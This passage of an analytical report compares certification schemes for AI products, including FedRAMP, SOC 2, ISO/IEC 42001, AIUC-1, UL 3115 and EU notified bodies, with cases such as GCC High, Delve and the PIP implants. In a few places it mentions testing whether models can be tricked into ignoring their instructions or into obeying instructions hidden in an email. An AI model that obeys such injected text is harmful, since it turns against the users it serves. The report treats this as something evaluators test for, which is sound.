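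FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the priority list on 2 September 2025. By December three services had qualified, and FedRAMP expected all three to complete the low-impact pilot in January 2026. It planned to assess them itself, which it had never done before. This would save the vendors the cost of an outside firm and avoid the conflict of interest in paying one. But FedRAMP would be reviewing its own work, and nobody outside the programme would have tested the services on the government's behalf.

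By November 2026, agencies could choose among Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini for Government, although the last two held only pilot certifications. Nearly 100 products had started the 20x process, including some from Anthropic. Will reports that Perplexity's certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its enterprise service.

### What the certification covers

GAO explains that FedRAMP classes a service as low, moderate or high impact according to how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that the service works when the agency needs it.

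None of these properties concerns the quality of a model's answers. If the agency that sorts letters from the public buys a Class C chatbot, the certification doesn't show whether the model files disability claims as general complaints or makes more mistakes with letters in broken English. The certification also doesn't address dangerous capabilities, since a model that gives any user competent help with a cyberattack could run on well-defended servers.

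The class label "Moderate" describes the damage a security failure could do, but an official could easily take it as a rating of the AI. Perplexity added to the confusion in its announcement, which Will quotes, by linking its certification to a commitment to provide accurate AI to public servants.

Waterman's letter left the remaining questions to agencies, which would assess the AI services for their "particular use cases". FedRAMP planned for its staff to review the packages with the agencies, although the packages contain only security evidence.

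In principle, FedRAMP could use the same procedures for other kinds of evidence, because a package, a public listing and a separate agency decision would work for any subject. Indicators for AI behaviour would be much harder to write. An administrator account either requires a second proof of identity or it doesn't, however the customer uses the service, but an acceptable error rate depends on the task. Extending FedRAMP to AI behaviour would probably work best for tests whose results mean much the same to every agency, such as whether users can trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

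### When agencies already depend on the product

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a package of Microsoft's Office services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

An outside assessor examined Microsoft's GCC High first, and the Justice Department then evaluated it itself. The department authorized the service in early 2020 and soon used it throughout its offices. The package reached FedRAMP's reviewers that April. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, and agreed to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy. A former reviewer said that the paper left out where the data is encrypted and decrypted along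 the way, and that the reviewers never got beyond email.

According to a former reviewer, both assessors that Microsoft hired, Coalfire and later Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to Kratos losing its accreditation.

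FedRAMP ended its review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorization. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, and the department's chief information officer supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP chooses the assessors, so its refusal to believe them was not Microsoft's problem. He had a point, because a scheme that relies on recognized assessors makes little sense if its own staff don't trust their reports.

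By then other agencies and defence contractors were using GCC High, partly because they took the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that it met federal standards. A new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024 and managed to examine only two of the product's many services. It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted that refusing authorization would affect several agencies already using the product. On 26 December 2024 FedRAMP authorized GCC High, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks.

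Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and has met the conditions. It blames the dispute over diagrams on FedRAMP's lack of a standard for drawing them, and says FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 team's findings. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

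Reviewers could not determine whether GCC High was secure, so the case doesn't show that it was insecure. ProPublica's account of the negotiations depends partly on anonymous sources, and Microsoft disputes much of it. The evidence for why the product was approved is stronger, because it comes from the review team's own summary. Agencies' reliance on the product had become an argument for approving it. Each new agency that used it made refusal harder without adding any evidence that it was secure. The presumption of adequacy then applied to the package even though its cover report described its deficiencies.

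GSA's reply would be reasonable if agencies used the information FedRAMP gives them. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write OMB's 2024 policy on FedRAMP, objected that the public expects FedRAMP to be more than a "paper-pusher". ProPublica also found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) supports this with a small sample of eight cloud systems at four agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the systems, and they did not always look at the monitoring reports that vendors sent them.

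AI services may spread even faster than GCC High did. In November 2026 FedRAMP said that agencies across government were already widely using products with pilot certifications, though it lacked the data to demonstrate this. These products had passed a FedRAMP review, if only under pilot rules, while GCC High had not passed one when it spread. But if a later review found a serious flaw in a chatbot that hundreds of thousands of civil servants used every day, FedRAMP would face the same pressure to approve the chatbot anyway.

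Low prices add to the risk of dependence. FedRAMP described the priority AI services as "heavily discounted". *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the government's AI deals with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave it after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, and warns that such offers carry a cost.

FedRAMP put its warning about GCC High in a cover report attached to the package, where an agency would see it only if someone there opened the file. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has had a milder option than refusal. Its Marketplace can list a service as certified but "in remediation", and product pages show whether the vendor is under a corrective action plan.

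## Assurance that buyers demand: SOC 2 and AI management certificates

Private buyers have no equivalent of FedRAMP. A bank that wants to know whether an AI vendor protects the bank's data usually asks for a SOC 2 report, which the vendor hires an accounting firm to produce. The vendor pays once for the part of the review that all its customers need, and sends them all the same report.

In *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*, Rieben (2026) compares AI today with cloud computing in 2010, when companies were moving payroll and customer databases to vendors they had vetted with spreadsheet questionnaires. Some large buyers then began to insist on an independent audit, and within a few years a vendor could not close a big sale without one, though no law required it. Rieben expects AI buyers to follow the same path. Rieben is a partner at Linford & Co, which sells such audits, but this is a fair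 account of how a private standard became nearly compulsory.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control is a measure a company takes against a risk, such as a quarterly check on which employees can open customer files. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains that the CPA's opinion on a vendor's controls gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and that state law allows only licensed CPAs to do this work.

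The auditor judges the controls against AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor chooses how many of the five areas to include. It also chooses its own controls, since the criteria only set goals. Two vendors can therefore both have favourable reports even if one was examined only on security and the other on all five areas. This is why Pawlicki objects to the phrase "SOC 2 certified", which implies that every company has passed the same test.

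A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If a vendor requires a second engineer to approve each software release, the auditor for a Type 1 report checks that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks a sample of releases for the approvals.

If an approval is missing, the auditor records an exception. The auditor can still give a favourable opinion if exceptions are minor or other controls make up for them. Sometimes the auditor can't test a control. The usual example is a security incident response plan, because a vendor may go the whole period without an incident. The auditor should then note in the report that the control was not tested.

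In a SOC 2 report, the vendor writes the system description and management's assertion, while the auditor writes the opinion and describes the tests and their results. The report's value depends on this division of labour.

### What a bank's risk officer can learn from one

Suppose the AI vendor sends the bank a Type 2 report on security and confidentiality for January to June. The bank's risk officer should first check that the system description covers the product the bank is buying. The examination may have covered only the vendor's older document-search service and not the language model it launched in May.

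If the report covers the model, the officer can learn which controls the vendor has, how the auditor tested each one and what problems the auditor found. For example, the auditor might have sampled 25 releases and found two without approval, and the vendor might have explained that engineers were repairing an outage. The officer can ask what those two releases changed and write a stricter rule into the contract.

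The report won't show how often the model misstates an overdraft fee. Adding the processing integrity criteria would not by itself provide that information, because the auditor would still test the vendor's controls over processing rather than check the model's answers. The period covered by the report also ends in June. If the vendor replaces the model in July, the officer can infer from the earlier tests that somebody probably approved the change, but not that the approver looked at overdraft fees.

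Rieben suggests adding AI controls to an existing SOC 2 examination, including model validation, the handling of training data, version control and monitoring for declining performance. The officer could then see whether the vendor tests its models before release. But if the control requires only a test, a vendor could meet it and still release a model that did badly.

### Certificates for AI management and for AI agents

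ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. According to Rieben, certifiers review the organisation's documents and test its controls on transparency, bias, human oversight and data management, then return every year. They examine processes, so a hospital can learn from the certificate that its vendor has a procedure for finding and fixing errors in summaries, but not how many errors remain.

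ISO/IEC (2025) released a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, on 7 July 2025. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as an addition to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. It is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop or use AI. National accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page lists accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. Not every certifier has such an accreditation, so buyers have reason to check for one.

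AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to examine behaviour as well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as issuing refunds or changing a booking. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes four steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, help the vendor close them, and then attack the agent with realistic tests for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe actions and harmful outputs. An audit firm then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman says the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

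Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Quarterly testing suits a product that changes often much better than an annual audit does. But Zeltser also points out that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society, so a certificate doesn't mean that AIUC ran technical tests for every requirement.

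| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Controls over a system that the vendor describes | How an organisation manages AI | One deployment of an AI agent |
| Processes or behaviour | Processes | Processes | Both, with quarterly tests of behaviour |
| Result | An auditor's opinion and a detailed report | A certificate | A certificate, with an audit report |
| Who checks the evaluator | State accountancy boards and peer reviewers | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |

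A vendor can hold all three. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. The schemes examine different things, but Schellman, the first firm that the American accreditation body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, notes a significant overlap between that standard and AIUC-1. Using one audit firm for both could avoid some of the duplicated work.

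The last row of the table shows AIUC-1's main weakness. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also tests safeguards that its own staff have just helped build. Zeltser adds that the vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit, and that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That incentive could be real, but its strength depends on how much of the insured risk AIUC keeps rather than passes to other insurers.

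Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence, check which model version, tools and data it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results. When assessing the vendor that replaced its model in March, buyers would find those results more useful than the certificate.

### Speed, price and peer review

A vendor that wants a SOC 2 report mainly to close a sale has little reason to pay for a thorough examination. Software companies have built a business serving such vendors. Dozens now sell tools for preparing SOC 2 evidence, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign the opinion, so some send clients to networks of CPA firms, often small ones. The tools can save work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems instead of relying on dozens of emailed screenshots.

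Problems start when the software company sets the price and deadline and the auditor has to fit the examination to them. Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said mid-sized audit firms are under intense pressure on fees. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, similarly argues that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Linton and the commentary's auditor compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but it fits the way vendors buy these reports.

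The main check on quality is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a CPA firm's work, normally every three years. AICPA makes SOC 2 a "must select" category, so reviewers must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. They read the working papers, which customers cannot see, as well as the finished reports.

AICPA tightened its peer review of SOC 2 work in 2026. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that in May the institute warned reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal a problem. If a firm finishes its examinations suspiciously fast, reviewers should usually compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in about five examinations from different partners. Identical ones count as failures to follow professional standards, and the firm may have to revise its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review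 completed work. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 work as a risk factor.

These are sensible changes, but a firm could sign many poor reports between reviews. Peer review also doesn't cover people who sign reports without a licence, or CPAs who should have enrolled and haven't. Pawlicki says both groups are breaking state law, so finding them is left to state authorities.

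### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of producing fake compliance reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver worked with people at other client companies and used a spreadsheet, leaked in December, that linked to reports on hundreds of Delve's customers. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them.

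The 259 Type 2 reports are more troubling. According to DeepDelver, they all contained the same test procedures and results, and all listed the same four controls as untestable because the relevant events had not happened. If that is true, none of these clients had a security incident, a significant change of key staff or a departing customer during the period. One of the repeated sentences was missing the same word each time. Some files contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its company. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms simply signed what Delve had written.

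Delve denies this. According to its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company gives customers a draft, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supply. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that touched audits.

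Standard controls are a good explanation for identical descriptions of controls but a poor one for identical results, which should depend on what happened at each company. However, Delve described the leaked files as drafts, and the final reports could be sound if the auditors later replaced the ready-made results with their own. Comparing a few dozen signed reports with their drafts and the auditors' working papers would give strong evidence of whether they did.

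Some customers and backers acted without waiting for that. Inc. reports that several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to rival platforms. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports may be liable if the reports are flawed. One supplier's files can't show how common the problem is, and Pawlicki maintains that most SOC 2 work is done properly.

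### Whether buyers read the reports

Defenders of SOC 2 can point out that buyers get the whole report to read, so a careful buyer can reject it if the tests look generic or the auditor relied mainly on asking the client questions.

The evidence that few buyers look closely is thin. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes purchasing teams that demand the report and move on once it arrives, and DeepDelver recalls that "quite a few enterprises" never opened it. Both accounts are impressions. DeepDelver also recalls stricter buyers who asked to see the penetration test (a simulated attack) and the latest risk assessment. The company could not honestly produce them and lost several deals as a result. It is unknown how many buyers check this closely.

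Template reports are harder for even a diligent reader to detect, because the evidence of copying is that one client's report matches another's. Terry O'Brien of Schellman spots templates by comparing five reports from the same provider. Peer reviewers now do much the same, and DeepDelver needed the leaked files to compare reports. But SOC 2 reports are confidential and auditors restrict them to specified readers, so the bank normally sees only its own vendor's report. A shared store of reports would let supervisors or a group of banks make the comparison. The AICPA is instead exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating audit firms a badge of quality.

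## Competing laboratories under one recognition scheme: UL

When a factory buys a forklift charger, its managers rely on a small mark on the casing, such as the letters UL in a circle, instead of a report. The mark means that a laboratory has certified the charger to a published safety standard. UL stands for Underwriters Laboratories, and the underwriters were fire insurers. Brady (2026), in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*, reports that UL's mark goes on about 22 billion products a year.

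### From fire insurance to workplace law

In 1893 American fire insurers were close to collapse. The Hustle's *The tiny logos behind a global power shift* describes devastating city fires every few years and a warning from the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, that one more disaster could finish the industry. Electric lighting was adding a hazard that few insurers understood. Marketplace (2016) traces UL to William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who worked for the insurers. He opened a testing bureau in Chicago. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the bureau ran its first test, on non-combustible insulation, on 24 March 1894. Its first safety standard covered tin-clad fire doors and is now in its 21st edition.

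Insurers of buildings with electric wiring all wanted to know whether the same cables and lamps would start a fire, so one test could serve them all. The insurers' own association owned the bureau, so the people who relied on its findings also controlled it. That safeguard has gone because manufacturers now choose and pay their laboratory.

Building rules then spread the mark beyond insurance. Most US states have adopted some version of the National Electrical Code, which dates from 1897, and the local inspectors who enforce it usually look for a laboratory's mark before approving equipment. Workplace law went further. According to OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999), the agency's rules before 1988 required or implied that only two private laboratories could certify products: UL and Factory Mutual, which also had its roots in insurance. Manufacturers of electrical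 equipment for factories therefore needed approval from one of them.

### Opening the market to rival laboratories

Other laboratories complained that the rules cost them business. OSHA proposed an overhaul in 1984, and in April 1988 it replaced the two names with a definition that any laboratory could try to meet. OSHA's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires such a laboratory (an NRTL) to have the staff and equipment for the tests, control the use of its mark, and have procedures for producing unbiased findings and handling complaints. An NRTL must also be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests and the employers who use them.

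OSHA recognises a laboratory for particular test standards, so permission to certify chargers does not extend to fire doors. Under the 1999 procedures, an assessor spent two or three days at the laboratory, OSHA published a preliminary finding for public comment, and recognition lasted five years. The laboratories pay fees to cover this supervision. UL goes through the same process as its rivals. In February 2026, OSHA invited comments on UL's application to widen its recognition (*UL LLC*, 2026).

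Manufacturers can now choose among recognised laboratories. Eurofins' *NRTL Standards*, a page by one of UL's competitors, calls the need for UL's approval a common misconception. All recognised laboratories certify to the same published standards, and OSHA accepts any of their marks. However, OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) allowed a laboratory either to accept another's test data or to repeat the tests, so a manufacturer that switched laboratories might have had to pay for the same test twice.

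Competition can also reward leniency, for example in factory inspections. FM Approvals, Factory Mutual's successor, used to arrange audits with its customers in advance "for courtesy and logistical reasons" (FM Approvals, *OSHA mandates unannounced audits*, 2020). A 2019 OSHA directive required every laboratory to conduct its audits unannounced, and the agency later extended the compliance deadline to October 2021. A laboratory that made this change alone might have annoyed its customers and lost some of them. Because the rule applied to every laboratory, customers could not avoid unannounced audits by switching to a competitor.

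### How a charger earns and keeps its mark

The forklift charger would go through roughly these steps with UL:

1. The manufacturer picks a laboratory that OSHA recognises for the relevant standard, and agrees to pay it.
2. The laboratory examines the design and tests samples. It might block the charger's vents, for instance, and measure how hot the casing gets.
3. If the charger meets the standard, the laboratory certifies it and writes a procedure that records its construction and components.
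4. A field engineer inspects the first production run and confirms that the factory is making the same product. UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services* calls this the Initial Production Inspection.
5. Engineers keep returning. For electrical appliances, UL (2020) describes visits that are normally unannounced and usually take place at least four times a year.
6. If the manufacturer needs to change the construction, it submits the change to the laboratory.

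According to UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), field engineers pick representative samples at random and record any fault in a "variation notice". UL Solutions' *Behind the UL Mark* (2026) describes one of these engineers, Adam Kody, inspecting nine products at a control panel factory in Illinois. On one he looked for a barely visible hole. He also checked the paint, because some enclosures need a corrosion-resistant coating. To keep the mark, a product's components must "perfectly match what is on file".

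The mark covers only what the laboratory tested. Kenneth Ross, a product safety lawyer, gave Marketplace the example of a hoverboard with a certified battery. The hoverboard might not explode, but it can still run its rider into a wall.

### Writing the standard and selling the test

UL writes and sells many of the standards that it and competing laboratories use to test products. *UL Certification is a Band-Aid*, a post on the hobbyist site Missing Remote, objects to this and points out that rival laboratories lack UL's brand recognition. UL could also favour test methods that suit its own equipment, or prepare for a new standard before its rivals have seen it.

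OSHA's rule limits UL's control over test standards. A standard generally has to come from a process that considers the views of industry, users, consumers and government, or have the approval of a national standards body. OSHA must evaluate any other standard before a laboratory can use it. The split between UL's standards writers and UL Solutions also helps, although the two remain in the same group. For chargers, the objection to UL's role in writing standards is fairly weak, because rivals can buy the standard, test to it and sell a mark that OSHA treats as equal to UL's. The objection would be much stronger if UL wrote the requirements without considering those groups' views and nobody else certified to them.

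### What has to be true of the product

A certificate for a charger is useful because the product stays the same, the tests give repeatable results, engineers know how chargers fail, and a few samples can represent a whole production run. A general-purpose AI model meets some of these conditions better than others.

**Stability.** The vendor in the earlier example replaced its model a week after passing its checks. An inspector's job would be easier than Kody's in one respect, because software can compute a digital fingerprint of a model file and show at once whether it has changed. But the inspector would need access to the vendor's servers, and the fingerprint would miss changes to the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which also affect its answers.

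Allowing small changes is harder. In 1995 OSHA let manufacturers keep their certification, under supervision, after substituting an interchangeable part, such as an equivalent switch from another supplier. Engineers know which properties make two switches equivalent. An average score on a medical test would be a poor basis for calling two versions of a language model interchangeable, because one version could drop more allergies from patients' notes and still get the same score.

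Two laboratories that measure the temperature of the same charger should get nearly the same answer. Language models are harder to test repeatably because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Evaluators can ask many questions and report an error rate, but measuring rare errors takes a lot of questions. Suppose a laboratory asks a bank's chatbot 1,000 questions about fees and finds no mistakes. The true error rate *p* could still be about 0.3%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass this test 5% of the time (*p* solves (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05). If the chatbot answers 100,000 such questions in a month, that rate would mean about 300 wrong answers.

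Chargers can overheat, catch fire and give people shocks, and the people who write standards for them can draw on more than a century of accidents. Some failures of language models are also familiar enough to test for, such as inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in an email. But the list of known failures is much less complete for a general-purpose model, because customers keep finding new uses for it and each can go wrong in different ways. A model that only detects faults in one type of machine can fail in far fewer ways.

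Inspectors sample chargers because no two are exactly alike. Copies of a model file are identical, so testing one is as good as testing them all, but people's questions vary. A thousand test questions are a sample of all the conversations the model will have, and the evaluator doesn't know what most of those will look like. The hospital is in a better position than the laboratory to choose test cases for its summaries.

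These conditions suit an AI product with a fixed version and a narrow job much better than the general-purpose model it runs on. They also suggest that a certificate for a chatbot should report an error rate, with its uncertainty, for a stated task and settings.

### UL's certificate for AI products

UL Solutions published UL 3115, its requirements for certifying AI-based products, on 31 October 2025. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to individual products. The company's page, *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, divides the requirements into technical, ethical and governance matters, including reliability, bias, data protection and how the developer manages the product over its life. Its examples range from fault detection in machinery to customer-service applications built on large language models, so the bank's chatbot could qualify.

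UL Solutions issued the first two certificates in March 2026 (UL Solutions, 2026). One went to Omniconn's platform for managing smart buildings and the other to the data centre energy management system made by Qcells, a clean-energy company. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* explains that the Qcells software uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and expected demand to plan a data centre's energy use. Operators review each plan before it affects any equipment. The Qcells certificate covers one control component with a narrow job and human review of its output, so it avoids many of the difficulties of certifying a general-purpose model.

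UL's accounts conflict on how much it tests. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), a May interview, chief scientist Robert Slone says the company delivers these services "entirely through document review". Yet the Qcells case study lists demonstrations, customer-run tests, tests that UL's staff witnessed, and stress testing. Slone may have meant only that UL doesn't physically test hardware, or the service may have changed after the first certificates. A buyer should ask which results UL produced or watched and which it only read about, because a vendor's documents cover the tests the vendor chose to run.

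Slone says the certificate applies only to a specific version and use at a particular time, and that UL expects to monitor certified products and recertify them. The vendor's new model would therefore need another evaluation.

UL 3115 lacks two of the protections that apply to the charger, and in both respects it is more like AIUC-1 than like UL's certification of electrical products. First, it is an "outline of investigation", which UL can revise quickly because it is not yet a formal standard. UL's engineers work with customers to identify the risks, a narrower group than OSHA's rule requires for a test standard. Second, OSHA recognises laboratories standard by standard, so UL's long record with electrical equipment does not amount to a government finding that it can assess AI.

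UL Solutions also sells AI training, advice and checks on marketing claims, according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. In its European medical-device business, the company tells customers that it cannot act as both their certifier and their consultant, but AI customers can buy both a certificate and advice from it. General training on how to document a model probably does little harm, but help with the product that UL is about to judge would recreate the conflict of interest that the company avoids with medical devices.

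### Whether insurers are asking for evaluations

Jennifer Scanlon, UL Solutions' chief executive, told Brady that customers want a standard whether or not governments regulate AI. She was describing companies that want to reassure their own buyers, which creates weaker demand than an insurer refusing to cover a building.

The start-up AIUC, which sells insurance for the AI agents it certifies, comes closest to the old arrangement, but the fire insurers' bureau served a whole industry. It is unclear whether large insurers have begun to require an independent evaluation before covering AI risks, and one start-up's policies are not good evidence that they have.

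Fire insurers also had stronger reasons to pay for testing than AI insurers do. They covered burnt buildings whatever caused the fire, and they could count their losses. An insurer that can't estimate the risk of an AI product can exclude it from the policy without testing anything. Many losses may never reach an insurer, for example if thousands of customers each pay a small fee that a chatbot told them they wouldn't owe. Insurers would have more reason to demand evaluations if they widely sold cover for AI failures and had enough claims to learn which test results predict a loss.

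## One certificate for a whole market: CE marking and notified bodies

If the manufacturer of the forklift charger sells in Europe, it prints CE on the casing. The UL mark shows that a laboratory has tested the charger, while the CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU law. For most electrical equipment, the manufacturer can make that statement without hiring an outside assessor. Riskier products, such as pacemakers, first need a certificate from a notified body. A certificate from a notified body in any member state allows the product to be sold in all 27.

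### How a product earns the mark

EU product laws set essential requirements in general terms. A law may require that equipment not give people electric shocks, for example, without specifying how thick the insulation must be. European standards organisations set out the details in "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. A manufacturer can choose another design but must then show by other means that the product complies.

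Lawmakers also decide how much outside checking each kind of product needs. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe eight common procedures, modules A to H, that most EU product laws draw on. Under Module A the manufacturer checks everything itself. Under Module B a notified body examines the design, and under Module H it audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. The Commission advises lawmakers to pick the least burdensome modules that suit the product and its hazards.

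National authorities can't then insist on approving the product themselves for risks that the EU law already covers. They have given up more control than US agencies have under FedRAMP. They still have market surveillance powers, which let them check products on sale, demand the paperwork and order unsafe products off the market. These checks may come after customers have started using the product.

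### Keeping the bodies equal

Manufacturers can choose any notified body in the EU that covers their type of product, so one careless body could let unsafe products into every EU country. EU law tries to prevent this by controlling who becomes a notified body and what happens to one that performs badly. The AI Act follows this usual pattern. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets it out in full.

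1. Each member state has a notifying authority. A testing firm applies to it, ideally with an accreditation certificate.
2. The authority checks the firm's staff, procedures, insurance and independence. A notified body can't design or sell the systems it assesses, or do consultancy that might compromise its judgement.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is where the name "notified body" comes from. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it isn't. If anyone objects, the Commission decides.
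4. The authority keeps monitoring the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If a member state fails to act against a body that no longer qualifies, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself.

The ban on consultancy is stricter than the rules for UL's AI certificate or AIUC-1, but the client-pays model remains.

Under medical device law, a team that includes a Commission representative and experts from other member states assesses a certification body alongside the national authority before a member state designates it. This lets other countries inspect a body whose certificates they will rely on. Under the AI Act, other countries normally see only the notification and its supporting documents.

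Joint assessment has not made the bodies work alike. In the preamble to a regulation on medical device bodies, the European Union (2026) acknowledged "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the requirements on price quotations, deadlines and re-certification. According to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, the regulation gives all bodies at most 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, and 120 days to audit the manufacturer's quality system.

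### The PIP breast implants

The worst known failure of the system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across Europe. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants, and many later had them removed.

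TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and January 2010. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests of the implants or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little medical-grade gel. A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

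TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it and that its job had been to assess a quality system, not to test implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted this account of the job, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court left damages to national law.

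National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but ruled in another PIP case in 2020 that notified bodies can be liable to patients if they neglect their duties. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. So a certificate was valid throughout the EU, but a patient's chance of compensation from the body that issued it depended on where she sued and on what the court thought the body should have noticed from the evidence.

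The EU tightened its rules in 2013, when it introduced joint assessments and told notified bodies to make unannounced visits. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. During the unannounced audit, the body must test a sample of the devices or check that they match the approved design. Like OSHA's later rule for American laboratories, this obligation applies to every notified body.

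### Fewer bodies and longer queues

The 2017 regulation also made every medical device body apply for designation again. The EU had about 80 such bodies in 2012, but some left or lost their designation as scrutiny grew, before this requirement. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 held a designation under it. By 2025 the number had risen to about 50.

Having fewer bodies was not necessarily bad, because some of those that disappeared may have been the careless ones. But the new rules also required more work on each device, and manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications, and the bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to replace their old certificates. For several more years,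 patients would therefore keep receiving devices approved under the rules that PIP had exploited, though with closer supervision than before.

Stricter shared review can leave the approved evaluators unable to handle the demand. The authorities then have to keep products off the market or accept old approvals. Separate review can have queues too, but a slow regulator in one country doesn't hold up sales in the others.

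### Which AI systems need a notified body

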